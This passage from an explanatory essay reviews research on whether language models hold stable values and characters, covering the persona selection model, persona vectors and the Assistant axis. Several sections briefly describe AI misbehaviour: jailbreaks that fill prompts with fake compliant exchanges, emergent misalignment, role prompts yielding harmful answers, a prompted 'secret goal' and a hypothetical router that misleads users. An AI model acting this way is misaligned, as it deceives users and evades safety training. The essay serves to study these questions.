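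Political descriptions have a similar effect. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), simulated American voters disliked the opposing party more than real voters do. The simulated voters' descriptions included a marker of affective polarisation, the difference between people's feelings towards their own side and the other side. Removing that marker alone brought the exaggerated ratings back to the level in the American National Election Studies. Other statements affected other measures. Group membership, for example, affected judgments of each party's members. The experiment shows that the wording of a description can cause exaggeration, but not why the wording affects the model so much.

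The training text might also be more extreme than the population if people write mostly when they feel strongly. Suppose 30% of a group have strong views and each of them writes ten times as much as each of the others. Strong views would then make up 3 / (3 + 0.7), or 81%, of the group's text. Unless all the strong feelings were on one side, this would increase the spread of answers within the group, whereas the assistants reduce it. It could help explain why the base Llama that Ziaei tested gave answers more spread out than people's, although bad imitation would have the same effect.

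Researchers have isolated only one of these causes, post-training, by comparing matched models, and only for the moral biases. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan, the chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases, but the base version did not. Neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The base model learned from the same web text as the chatbot, which is evidence against the idea that the people who wrote that text had an unusually strong preference for inaction. A base model might look unbiased because it answers almost at random, as many did on the census questions. Centaur's results make this explanation less likely. They also suggest that the biases come from the kind of further training the chatbot received, rather than from further training in general.

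Maier, one of the researchers, blames the practice of rewarding responses that people rate highly. The experiment doesn't test that practice separately, and it covers only one model family. It also doesn't establish what causes caricature. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models doubled the differences between groups, but the experiments with names and descriptions show that the prompt matters too. To separate the causes, a researcher could give the base and chatbot versions of one model the same descriptions, with and without labels, and sample both at temperature 1.

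### Groups of interacting copies

Interaction between copies of a model can also exaggerate a preference that each copy hardly has on its own. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had copies play a naming game in which two randomly chosen copies each pick one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each copy's prompt contains the results of its last five games, and nobody tells the copies to agree as a group. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded the probability of each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then drew from those probabilities instead of running the model each time.

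Most groups settled on a single word. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. A few early chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so the model's systematic tendencies determine the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few combinations behaved differently, and large groups of Llama 3.1 often failed to agree on "old" or "young".

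Sometimes the group reversed the individual preference. Llama favoured "straight" over "gay" when it had no history, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A vote among independent copies couldn't produce this reversal, because adding voters would only make the initial favourite more likely to win. In the game, each copy also responds to its history, and it may switch to one word more readily than to the other. Choosing a word to win points isn't the same as expressing an opinion about the people it describes, and the study had no human groups for comparison. Still, the group's choice was hard to predict from a single copy. All four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4 converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

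## Does a model keep the same values from one context to the next?

In the naming game, copies of one network chose different words because their prompts contained different histories. A model's values might depend on context in the same way. Someone who ranks kindness above power will normally do so at any time of day, on paper or by phone. A model that resembles a typical person should be about as consistent. An exact mixture of writers would answer differently in separate conversations, and any clue about who was writing would also change its answers. If a model behaves like no one, the form of a question should affect its answers more than the content does.

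To tell these apart, researchers reword a question, translate it, reorder its answers or put unrelated text in front of it, all without changing its meaning. They also check whether a model's separate choices fit a single ranking and whether its description of itself matches what it does in a task.

### Jazz, chess and C++

Kovač and colleagues, who proposed the superposition metaphor, ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They gave a version of ChatGPT a questionnaire that scores ten personal values, including benevolence, power and tradition. In one experiment, each question followed a Wikipedia paragraph about a type of music. In another, it followed a short conversation about chess, grammar, history, a poem or a joke. In a third, the question appeared either as a chat message or inside a LaTeX document, a configuration file or a program in Python or C++. Changing the conversation or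 format significantly changed the scores for all ten values, and changing the type of music did so for nine.

The researchers compared these shifts with changes in people using Cohen's d, an effect size equal to the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation. The largest human change they found was 0.53, both in young adults over eight years and in students who had just read that people are kinder than most of us realise. ChatGPT's largest change was 5.86, in its score for power, when they asked the question in C++ instead of a chat message.

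These two numbers are hard to compare. The standard deviation for people reflects how much they differ from one another, while the one for ChatGPT reflects how much its score changed across 50 shuffles of the answer options. Suppose the average score rises by half a point in both cases. If the standard deviation is 1 for people and 0.1 for ChatGPT, d is 0.5 for people and 5 for ChatGPT. Kovač and colleagues concede that their analogy between people and answer orders isn't perfect.

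They also used a better measure, the correlation between one respondent's scores for the ten values on two occasions. It is 1 if the pattern of priorities stays the same and about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

| Respondent | What changed | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 12 | Three months passed | 0.83 |
| Swedish soldiers | Six months in Afghanistan | 0.75 |
| 20-year-olds | Eight years passed | 0.59 |
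| ChatGPT | Music paragraph | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| ChatGPT | Topic of conversation | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| ChatGPT | Format of the question | 0.05 to 0.86 |

After ChatGPT read a paragraph about a different type of music, its priorities among ten values were about as stable as a child's over three months. Across formats, correlations fell below 0.3 only when one of the formats was C++. The median correlation between chat and C++ was 0.00, possibly because the model often gave all ten values the same score in C++, which left no priorities to compare. If so, it answered like no one in C++ and somewhat like a person in other formats.

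The comparison is between a trivial change of format for the model and years of life for people, none of whom answered the questionnaire inside a computer program. That makes the model's low correlations striking, but the model is old. Kovač and colleagues tested five more models from the same period on the change of format and found average correlations from 0.13 to 0.49. They warn that a model can also look stable because it can't do the task and gives the same answer to everything.

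By the mixture formula, a paragraph about heavy metal should move the answers towards those of people who write about heavy metal. If the shifts matched the real differences between such groups, they would be evidence of a crowd; otherwise, they would be more like the effect of a badly designed form. Kovač and colleagues did not compare the shifts with the values of metal fans or C++ programmers, so their results don't show which is the case.

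### Rewording the question

Much early research on models' politics used the Political Compass Test, which uses people's responses to 62 statements to place them on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most of this research forced models to pick one of the listed answers. The models gave substantively different answers when the researchers removed that restriction, changed how they imposed it, or paraphrased the statements. The answers changed again when the researchers asked open-ended questions.

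However, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by David Rozado that models' political biases point the same way across different questionnaires. Both findings can be true, because a model's overall lean can be stable even when its individual answers aren't. Suppose a model gives the left-leaning answer to each of 62 statements with probability 0.7, independently each time. If it answers the same statement twice, its answers will match only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. But across all 62 statements, it will give more left-leaning than right-leaning answers about 99.9% of the time.

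In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a 0-to-1 scale, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their comparison.

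This undermines any claim that a model has the values of a particular country, since reversing the options could change which country it resembles. It is weaker evidence that a model is more changeable than a person. National averages are much closer together than individuals are, so a person could also shift by more than 0.114 without changing much.

The researchers then tested the assistants on a hiring decision instead of stated opinions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the assistants judged which letter was better. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect for some values, such as long-term against short-term thinking (effect size 0.77), and almost none for others, such as attitudes to hierarchy (0.02). Telling the assistant that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a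 career coach also had an effect for some values.

Khan and colleagues chose these roles because they thought all three should view a letter the same way. That is debatable, since an applicant wants to impress and a manager wants someone who will do the job. They took most of their other changes from survey research on people, whose ratings also depend on the scale, whether they have to give reasons and whether they see two options together. They didn't have people judge the same letters, so we can't tell which shifts are larger than they would be in people.

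### A stable pattern in word ratings

The best evidence that models differ in some lasting way comes from *Machine individuality*, in which Kriegmair and Wulff had ten post-trained models rate more than 100,000 words. To separate each model's particular reactions from bias and noise, they divided each rating into five parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + residual

Suppose a model rates "thunder" on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine), and the average of all ratings is 4. Models in general rate this word 1.5 points above average, which is the consensus about the word. This model also rates everything half a point too high, which is response bias. Its expected rating is therefore 6. If its rating averages only 4.8 over many repetitions, the 1.2-point difference is its particular reaction to the word. If it answers 5 on one occasion, the extra 0.2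 is the residual, or noise.

Consensus accounted for an average of 32.1% of the variance across the 14 scales, and model-specific reactions for 16.9%. Response bias and noise made up the remaining 51%. The model-specific share was smallest for how positive a word is, at 4.8%, and largest for how masculine or feminine it is, at 34%. A simulation without model-specific reactions produced a share below 0.04%, so chance can't explain the observed share.

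Each model's reactions also formed a pattern across scales. Kriegmair and Wulff used each model's unusual ratings on 13 scales to predict its unusual ratings on the fourteenth. A model's own ratings predicted these 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as another model's did. Drawing a crowd from the same public each time would not explain a pattern specific to each model, and neither would a flawed form. The pattern could reflect a character, but it could also reflect differences in training data or in what each network has learned about particular words.

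The study also barely tests the effect of context. Each word was presented in a new conversation with the same instructions for its scale, so the results show stability under repetition. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the fingerprint would stay the same if the model first read a paragraph about jazz, and whether it predicts anything else a model does.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

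In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the much bolder claim that language models have value systems and that these become more coherent as models grow. They tested 23 chat models on 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They asked each model to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per prompt at temperature 1, to estimate how often the model would choose each outcome.

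They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number representing how desirable it is. Because the choices vary, they gave each outcome a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². In this model, the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed choices.

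Suppose the variance is 0.5 for each of three gifts, so that the denominator is 1, and the means are 0 for a parrot, 1 for a kayak and 2 for a horse. The formula predicts that the model will choose the kayak over the parrot 84% of the time, the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, and the horse over the parrot 98% of the time. If the model actually chose the horse over the parrot only half the time, no set of means and variances could fit all three results. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treat a good fit on comparisons left out of the fitting as a sign of coherent preferences.

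Utility functions fit the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples were cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. A quarter would be cycles if a coin flip decided each choice. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

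Mazeika and colleagues directly tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stay consistent across contexts. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, reworded the questions and placed long software-engineering records before them. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across all these changes.

This result can be consistent with the experiments with C++ and reversed options because a fitted utility, like the political totals, combines many answers. Some of the outcomes it covers are also far more appealing than others. A model that always ranks $500,000 above $10, and both above an asteroid strike, will have highly correlated utilities across languages, even if its choices between similarly appealing outcomes change. The ranking of such unequal outcomes would be consistent in almost any competent account of what people want.

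Coherent choices don't by themselves rule out a crowd either. If a model chooses the kayak 84% of the time, the formula fits equally well whether one person wavers or 84% of a population always wants a kayak. It would fit badly for a population like Ann, Ben and Cleo, whose majority preferences form a cycle, but many populations have consistent majorities. Larger models also chose more decisively, which is stronger evidence against a crowd. A model that reproduced a crowd exactly would keep splitting on outcomes that divide people, however large it was. But these were all chat models, so the decisiveness could come from post-training.

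### The price of a life

The most widely discussed results concern the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N people from a given country as

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm and a and b are numbers estimated for each country. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a life in another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

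An exchange rate of this kind depends on how strongly the model's choices respond to the number of lives (a) and on its leaning toward each country (b). If a is the same for both countries, the rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. A rate of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3 when a is 1, but only 0.23 when a is 0.1. A model whose choices hardly depend on the number of lives can therefore appear to place very different values on different nationalities when it has only a slight leaning between them.

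Khan and colleagues objected to the format. They first asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, and found that it valued the lives unequally, much as Mazeika and colleagues had. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this. GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. It always took the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. They argue that always answering "A" expresses indifference when the format has no option for it, and that averaging over both orders converts it to an even split. Utilities fitted their data much better after averaging. But Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair in both directions, and the four-point scale still produced a ranking of countries,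 so averaging over order doesn't turn every case of declared indifference into a tie.

The forced choices may reveal a bias that the neutral option conceals, as they might in a person who denies being prejudiced. Or GPT-4o may have no meaningful preference, and the forced format may amplify trivial associations with the names of countries. We can't tell from either experiment which explanation is right, because both measured only stated preferences. A better test would have a model allocate scarce medicine among patients whose nationality is mentioned only in passing, and would let it divide the medicine equally.

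The objection doesn't refute the finding that GPT-4o's forced choices fit a utility function. Answering "No preference" for every pair is also perfectly coherent, because it gives every country the same utility. The problem is that GPT-4o's values differed between the two formats, even though it was coherent in each.

### What a model says about itself and what it does

We expect a person who describes herself as agreeable to be somewhat easier to get along with than someone who doesn't. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' self-descriptions also predict their behavior. They first gave two personality questionnaires to six base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training reduced variation in the scores across prompts, temperatures and repetitions by 40% for the five main personality traits and 45% for self-regulation,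 the ability to control oneself and pursue goals.

Post-training also made the traits correlate more as they do in people. Post-trained models that rated themselves as more conscientious and less neurotic also reported more self-regulation. But models that tended to choose the more flattering answer would show the same pattern. Han and colleagues note that some researchers dismiss such profiles as products of the prompt or the training data, while others, such as Serapio-García and colleagues, take them to reflect real patterns of behaviour.

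They then gave twelve post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. One measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carried a penalty. Another tested whether a model that had answered a moral dilemma would change its answer to agree with a user when shown the dilemma again with the user's opposing opinion. Others measured stereotyping and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

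Some larger models did better. The predicted direction held in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, but only the last figure was clearly above chance. All of these models are now old, and none was a reasoning model.

Han and colleagues' design makes a human-like result hard to obtain. In people, researchers find a link between agreeableness and conduct by comparing agreeable people with disagreeable ones. Han and colleagues instead fitted a separate statistical model for each language model, using 27 runs that differed only in the prompt, temperature and random draw. If a language model describes itself in nearly the same way every time, the differences between its scores are mostly noise, which can't predict behaviour. A model that always described itself as agreeable and always behaved agreeably would therefore show no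 link.

Their last experiment largely avoids this problem. They told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, but they gave way to a user's opinion about as often as before. Prompts for strong self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire scores but not the number of cards the models turned over. So a one-paragraph character description can control how a model answers a questionnaire without controlling what it does next, an inconsistency that people show only in part.

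### How consistent people are

People's conduct also depends heavily on circumstances. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who had time to spare, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those who were late. The philosopher John Doris uses such experiments in *Lack of Character* (2002) to defend situationism, the view that situations explain much of what we usually credit to character. He argues that few people have traits such as courage or compassion that hold across very different situations, and that they have narrower ones instead, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends.

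Critics of this view reply that a single act is a poor measure of a person. The psychologist Seymour Epstein found in the 1970s that people's behaviour was far more consistent when he averaged it over many days. Political totals and fitted utilities also combine many answers, which gives them the same advantage over single answers, so a fair comparison of people and models should average both or neither.

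Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda's *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995) argues that some variation across situations reflects a stable pattern of if-then responses, which is itself part of personality. The paper draws on observations of children at a summer camp. Two children might be equally aggressive overall, but one would lash out when other children teased him and the other when adults warned him. Each child's pattern tended to recur over the summer, so someone who knew it could predict when he would lash out, even though his aggression varied from one situation to the next.

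A language model's dispositions have the same if-then form, which suggests that checking whether its answers vary consistently with context is a fairer test than checking whether they ever change. A model that scores lower on benevolence whenever a question is written in C++ has a stable disposition. For each value, Kovač and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores across contexts, then checked whether the same pattern appeared after they shuffled the answer options. The average correlation was 0.42 for topics of conversation, 0.48 for music and 0.54 for formats. ChatGPT therefore had a recognisable pattern of responses to context, but reordering the options could partly disrupt it.

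On the available evidence, it is safer to conclude that models vary differently from people than that they vary more. People also respond to things that should be irrelevant, such as being late, which doesn't change what compassion requires. But we can see why a late student hurries on, and why teasing provokes one child and a warning provokes another. We have no similar explanation for why a person's priorities in life would depend on a file format. People's conduct is mainly what varies with the situation, while their stated values change slowly, but in the 2023 models the stated values also changed with the context. Later assistants seem steadier in some respects, since giving the eight models from 2026 a one-sentence identity barely changed their basic beliefs about the world, although it changed their answers to more specific questions.

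To find out whether models vary more than people do, researchers would have to test both several times in the same situations, making some irrelevant changes, such as reordering the options, and some relevant ones, such as adding a provocation. A person's answers should mostly stay the same after irrelevant changes and change consistently after relevant ones. An exact mixture of writers should respond to both kinds of change, but only to the extent that each is evidence about who is writing.

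## What post-training does to the many characters

Most of the models in these consistency tests were post-trained. Post-training might leave the base model's many characters in place and make one of them, the Assistant, the usual speaker, or it might replace them with something new. The persona selection model, a theory Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, is a version of the first possibility. They do not claim the idea is new, and they credit Andreas, among others.

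According to this theory, a network learns in pre-training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and imagined AI systems. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. We can therefore try to predict the chatbot's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

The Assistant need not be a single consistent character. In the theory, post-training leaves a probability distribution over possible Assistants, and the context narrows it further. For example, some users get around a chatbot's safety training by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant helps with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues explain that this works because the exchanges are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant in that conversation complies with everything. The theory therefore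 predicts that post-training replaces the base model's large, varied crowd of characters with a small crowd of similar ones. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, likewise describes post-training as shifting weight towards the assistant role without eliminating other roles.

Some odd behaviour fits this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained people's craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running some vending machines, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Developers have no obvious reason to reward such claims, but a character drawn from human writing would naturally make them. Models also seem to draw on fictional machines. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning as a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips,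 a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. These are anecdotes, and "our ancestors" could just be a common phrase in explanations of biology.

### Training examples as evidence

The theory also offers an explanation for why training on one kind of request can change a model's responses to others. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Training shifts weight toward versions of the Assistant that would have given the rewarded response and away from the rest, just as the mixture formula shifts weight among authors.

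In this example, which uses invented numbers, a network has three hypotheses about the Assistant, namely that it is candid, a flatterer or a contrarian. In the first training example, the Assistant tells a novelist that a chapter is dull. A candid Assistant would do this with probability 0.8, a flatterer with probability 0.1 and a contrarian with probability 0.9. In the second, the Assistant confirms that a correct sum is correct. A candid Assistant and a flatterer would each do this with probability 0.95, and a contrarian with probability 0.2.

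| | Candid | Flatterer | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| After the criticism of the chapter | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| After the confirmation of the sum | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The first example more than doubles the contrarian's weight, an unintended effect. It also raises the probability that the Assistant will dispute a correct sum from about 13% to 22%, although the example didn't involve arithmetic. The second example brings the contrarian's weight back down.

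In the strongest version of this view, fine-tuning only conditions the base model on such evidence. Real training can't match this exactly. Bayes's rule can never raise a weight of zero, yet models learn things in post-training that no earlier character knew, such as the format Anthropic's models use to operate software tools. Repeating an example also shouldn't add evidence, but training on it again usually changes the network further. Marks and colleagues consider the literal version too strong for the evidence, and say the network learns new facts about the Assistant, such as that it knows how to use the tools.

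One experiment they cite, by Berglund and colleagues, supports the looser version. The researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Information about a character had changed how the model played it, without any reward for the behaviour.

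Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly elsewhere. Such explanations are easy to construct after the fact. If training on insecure code had not made a model malicious, someone could have said that most people who write insecure code are just careless. The theory would be more convincing if researchers first measured which traits go together in the training text and then used the results to predict how a model would change.

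*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) derives a more testable prediction. If post-training selects a character the base model already has, examining the base model should explain a lot of the post-trained model's behaviour, or all of it under the strong form of the theory.

A test that asks a base model plain questions can miss a character the model is able to produce. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to instil a desired persona from the start of pre-training. On a multiple-choice test of the intended values, the resulting base model scored 52.1% and an ordinary one scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the difference between the two models appeared only after post-training. We would expect this from the mixture argument, because a question in plain text gives a base model little reason to answer as one particular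 character among many.

### Finding a trait inside a network

Researchers can also look for characters in a network's internal state. At each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. A direction is another list of the same length, and adding it to the activations while the model writes is called steering.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find directions for character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. To find a vector for "evil", researchers write one set of prompts that elicits cruelty and another that suppresses it. A second language model scores the responses, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and show the intended trait. They average the activations over each set and subtract one average from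 the other:

persona vector = average activations for the trait − average activations for its opposite

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 1) for evil responses and (2, 3) for harmless ones. The vector would be the difference, (3, −2). Adding half of it to a harmless state of (2, 3) gives (3.5, 2), halfway to the evil average. Subtracting the vector moves the state the other way. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use this to suppress traits that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

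Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the method to find out when such directions form. They looked for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 stages of Olmo 3 7B's pre-training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue a story about Alex, such as one in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet.

Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training. The vector for evil soon had nearly its full effect, while the one for humour had little effect even at the end. Vectors from these early stages still changed the behaviour of the fully post-trained model, although the similarity between the earliest and final directions was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score near 0.

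Post-training made the vectors less effective. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impoliteness vector. The evil and sycophancy vectors weakened at the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The researchers conclude that pretraining establishes the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

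The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. It covers four traits, and a trait is only one part of a character. Steering shows that the post-trained network still responds to a direction from before post-training, but not how much its ordinary behaviour depends on that direction. Other evidence does support the conclusion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotion in the activations of base models as accurately as in those of post-trained ones. Marks and colleagues mention a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it reads stories about characters who face one.

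Post-training adds some new features, often related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which these made up less than 1% of the features. However, they warn that current methods may find inherited features more easily than new ones, which would overstate the evidence for their theory.

### The Assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from lawyer and editor to ghost and hive. In each role, the models answered 240 questions, such as how they viewed people who take credit for others' work, under five prompts. The researchers discarded responses that were out of character, averaged the activations for each role, and calculated the directions along which these averages differed most.

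In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. When the models answered as themselves, their activations were almost at the consultants' end, about 3% of the way in from the edge. On each of the next nine directions they were at least 27% of the way in. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant axis as a simple difference:

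Assistant axis = average activations for default answers − average activations for all roles

The Assistant is therefore unlike the average character in this collection and closer to a professional helper. But the collection isn't a sample of the public, since it includes leviathans and swarms, so we can't infer from the Assistant's position at the edge how unusual it would be among people.

Steering along the axis changed which character wrote the answers. When researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the Assistant made the models less likely to play harmful characters. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers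 65–89% of the time when prompts assigned such a character, but at most 4.5% of the time when the same kinds of question came without one.

The researchers also tried intervening only when the activations moved too far from the Assistant. If the activations' component along the axis fell below a chosen minimum, they raised it to that minimum. This reduced harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and other skills. However, distance from the Assistant is only a rough indicator of harm. Angels and demons were about equally far away, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

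Lu and colleagues ran two tests of whether the axis exists before post-training. First, they gave the base version of Gemma the responses that its post-trained version had written and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The main directions were almost identical in the two models. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads them, but not that it would write them in the same way.

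In the second test, the researchers took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The researchers conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters in the base model, and that associations such as being an AI come later. They add that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant, since a role-playing prompt, or even an ordinary emotional conversation, can move them away from it.

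### A coin flip in the user's turn

If the Assistant is only one character among many, its preferences should affect only what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the user's words instead. In their example, the user says a coin flip will decide between two tasks. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the user reports the result.

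The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides, so a habit of writing "heads" could not explain the overall result. The post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

The result is surprising because neither the user's preferences nor the Assistant's can influence a fair coin. Post-training of this kind normally adjusts the network only on the Assistant's turns, with the user's turns as context. If it had only taught the network what one character says, predictions about the user's coin should have stayed as they were in the base model. Instead, something like the Assistant's preference affected the network's predictions about events the Assistant doesn't control.

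*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a similar bias in the Assistant's own turns. When asked to choose between activities at random, a model tended to choose those it preferred. Giving the model the current time as a source of randomness reduced the bias only partly, because the model often decided what the number meant after seeing it. A coin-flip tool reduced it much more, perhaps because heads has an obvious meaning as the first option. The bias is easier to explain in these turns, where the Assistant is the one choosing, than in the user's turn, where nobody is supposed to be.

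In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the coin-flip test on 13 matched pairs of open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Nguyen gave each model 400 versions of the text, balancing the order of the tasks and the sides of the coin. Almost all the base models treated the coin as fair, while most of the post-trained models favoured the harmless task. Ignoring other continuations, the probability of the harmless task was 54% for Llama 3.1 8B and 83% for Qwen 2.5 14B, and larger models generally showed a stronger bias. Gemma 3 4B was an unexplained exception that leaned slightly towards the harmful task.

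Nguyen also measured how strongly six of the models preferred each harmless task when asked directly as the Assistant. In all six, the harmful tasks that the model most strongly avoided tended to be the ones that most affected its coin flips, which makes it more likely that the two biases have a common source.

The bias seems to come from the Assistant rather than from what the network learned about users during safety training. That training contains many users who make harmful requests, so it should have made harmful outcomes seem more likely, but the models favoured harmless ones. Further training Llama 3.1 8B to answer innocent questions with bad financial or sports advice even reversed the bias. This training changed the Assistant without giving the model any evidence that users wanted harmful tasks.

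In the version of Olmo trained for conversation, the bias appeared at the DPO stage, which trains the model to favour some chat responses over others. A version trained for reasoning also had a DPO stage, but its training pairs compared good and bad reasoning, and the bias never appeared. The bias therefore seems to depend more on the content of the preferences than on DPO itself.

Nguyen leaves two explanations open. The network could still be a neutral predictor in which the Assistant's traits have spread to other speakers, or post-training could have given the predictor itself a preference. He suggests training models to play clearly different characters and checking whether the bias in the user's turn changes with the character. A matching change would not show which explanation is right if the training had altered both the character and the predictor.

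### Where agency could lie

The coin flip is relevant to whether the Assistant is the only source of agency in a chatbot. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean roughly having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about preferred outcomes. They describe a range of views on the question.

In one extreme view, the network is an agent with its own, possibly alien, goals, and it plays the Assistant only because this serves them. A popular image of this view is the shoggoth, a many-tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. Understanding the Assistant would then not be enough, because the agent behind it could override the character. In the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program. It has no goals, so any agency belongs to the characters it simulates.

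The router view is an intermediate position, on which post-training creates a fairly simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, for example, the network might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and then switch to a livelier character. The system as a whole would pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

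Marks and colleagues show how a router could mislead people even if none of the characters is dishonest. In their example, Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob only about events up to 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could create a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would honestly say that he didn't know, but the user would still be misled, just as the court in the discursive dilemma can be inconsistent when none of its three judges is.

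The coin flip and another observation about Claude Sonnet 4.5 both count against a strictly neutral simulator. When given the beginning of a document with instructions for making anthrax, with no user or Assistant in it, the model always changed the subject. Defenders of the operating-system view can reply that the Assistant's traits have spread to all the network's characters, or that post-training added something like a content filter. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. Another possibility is that the network has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.

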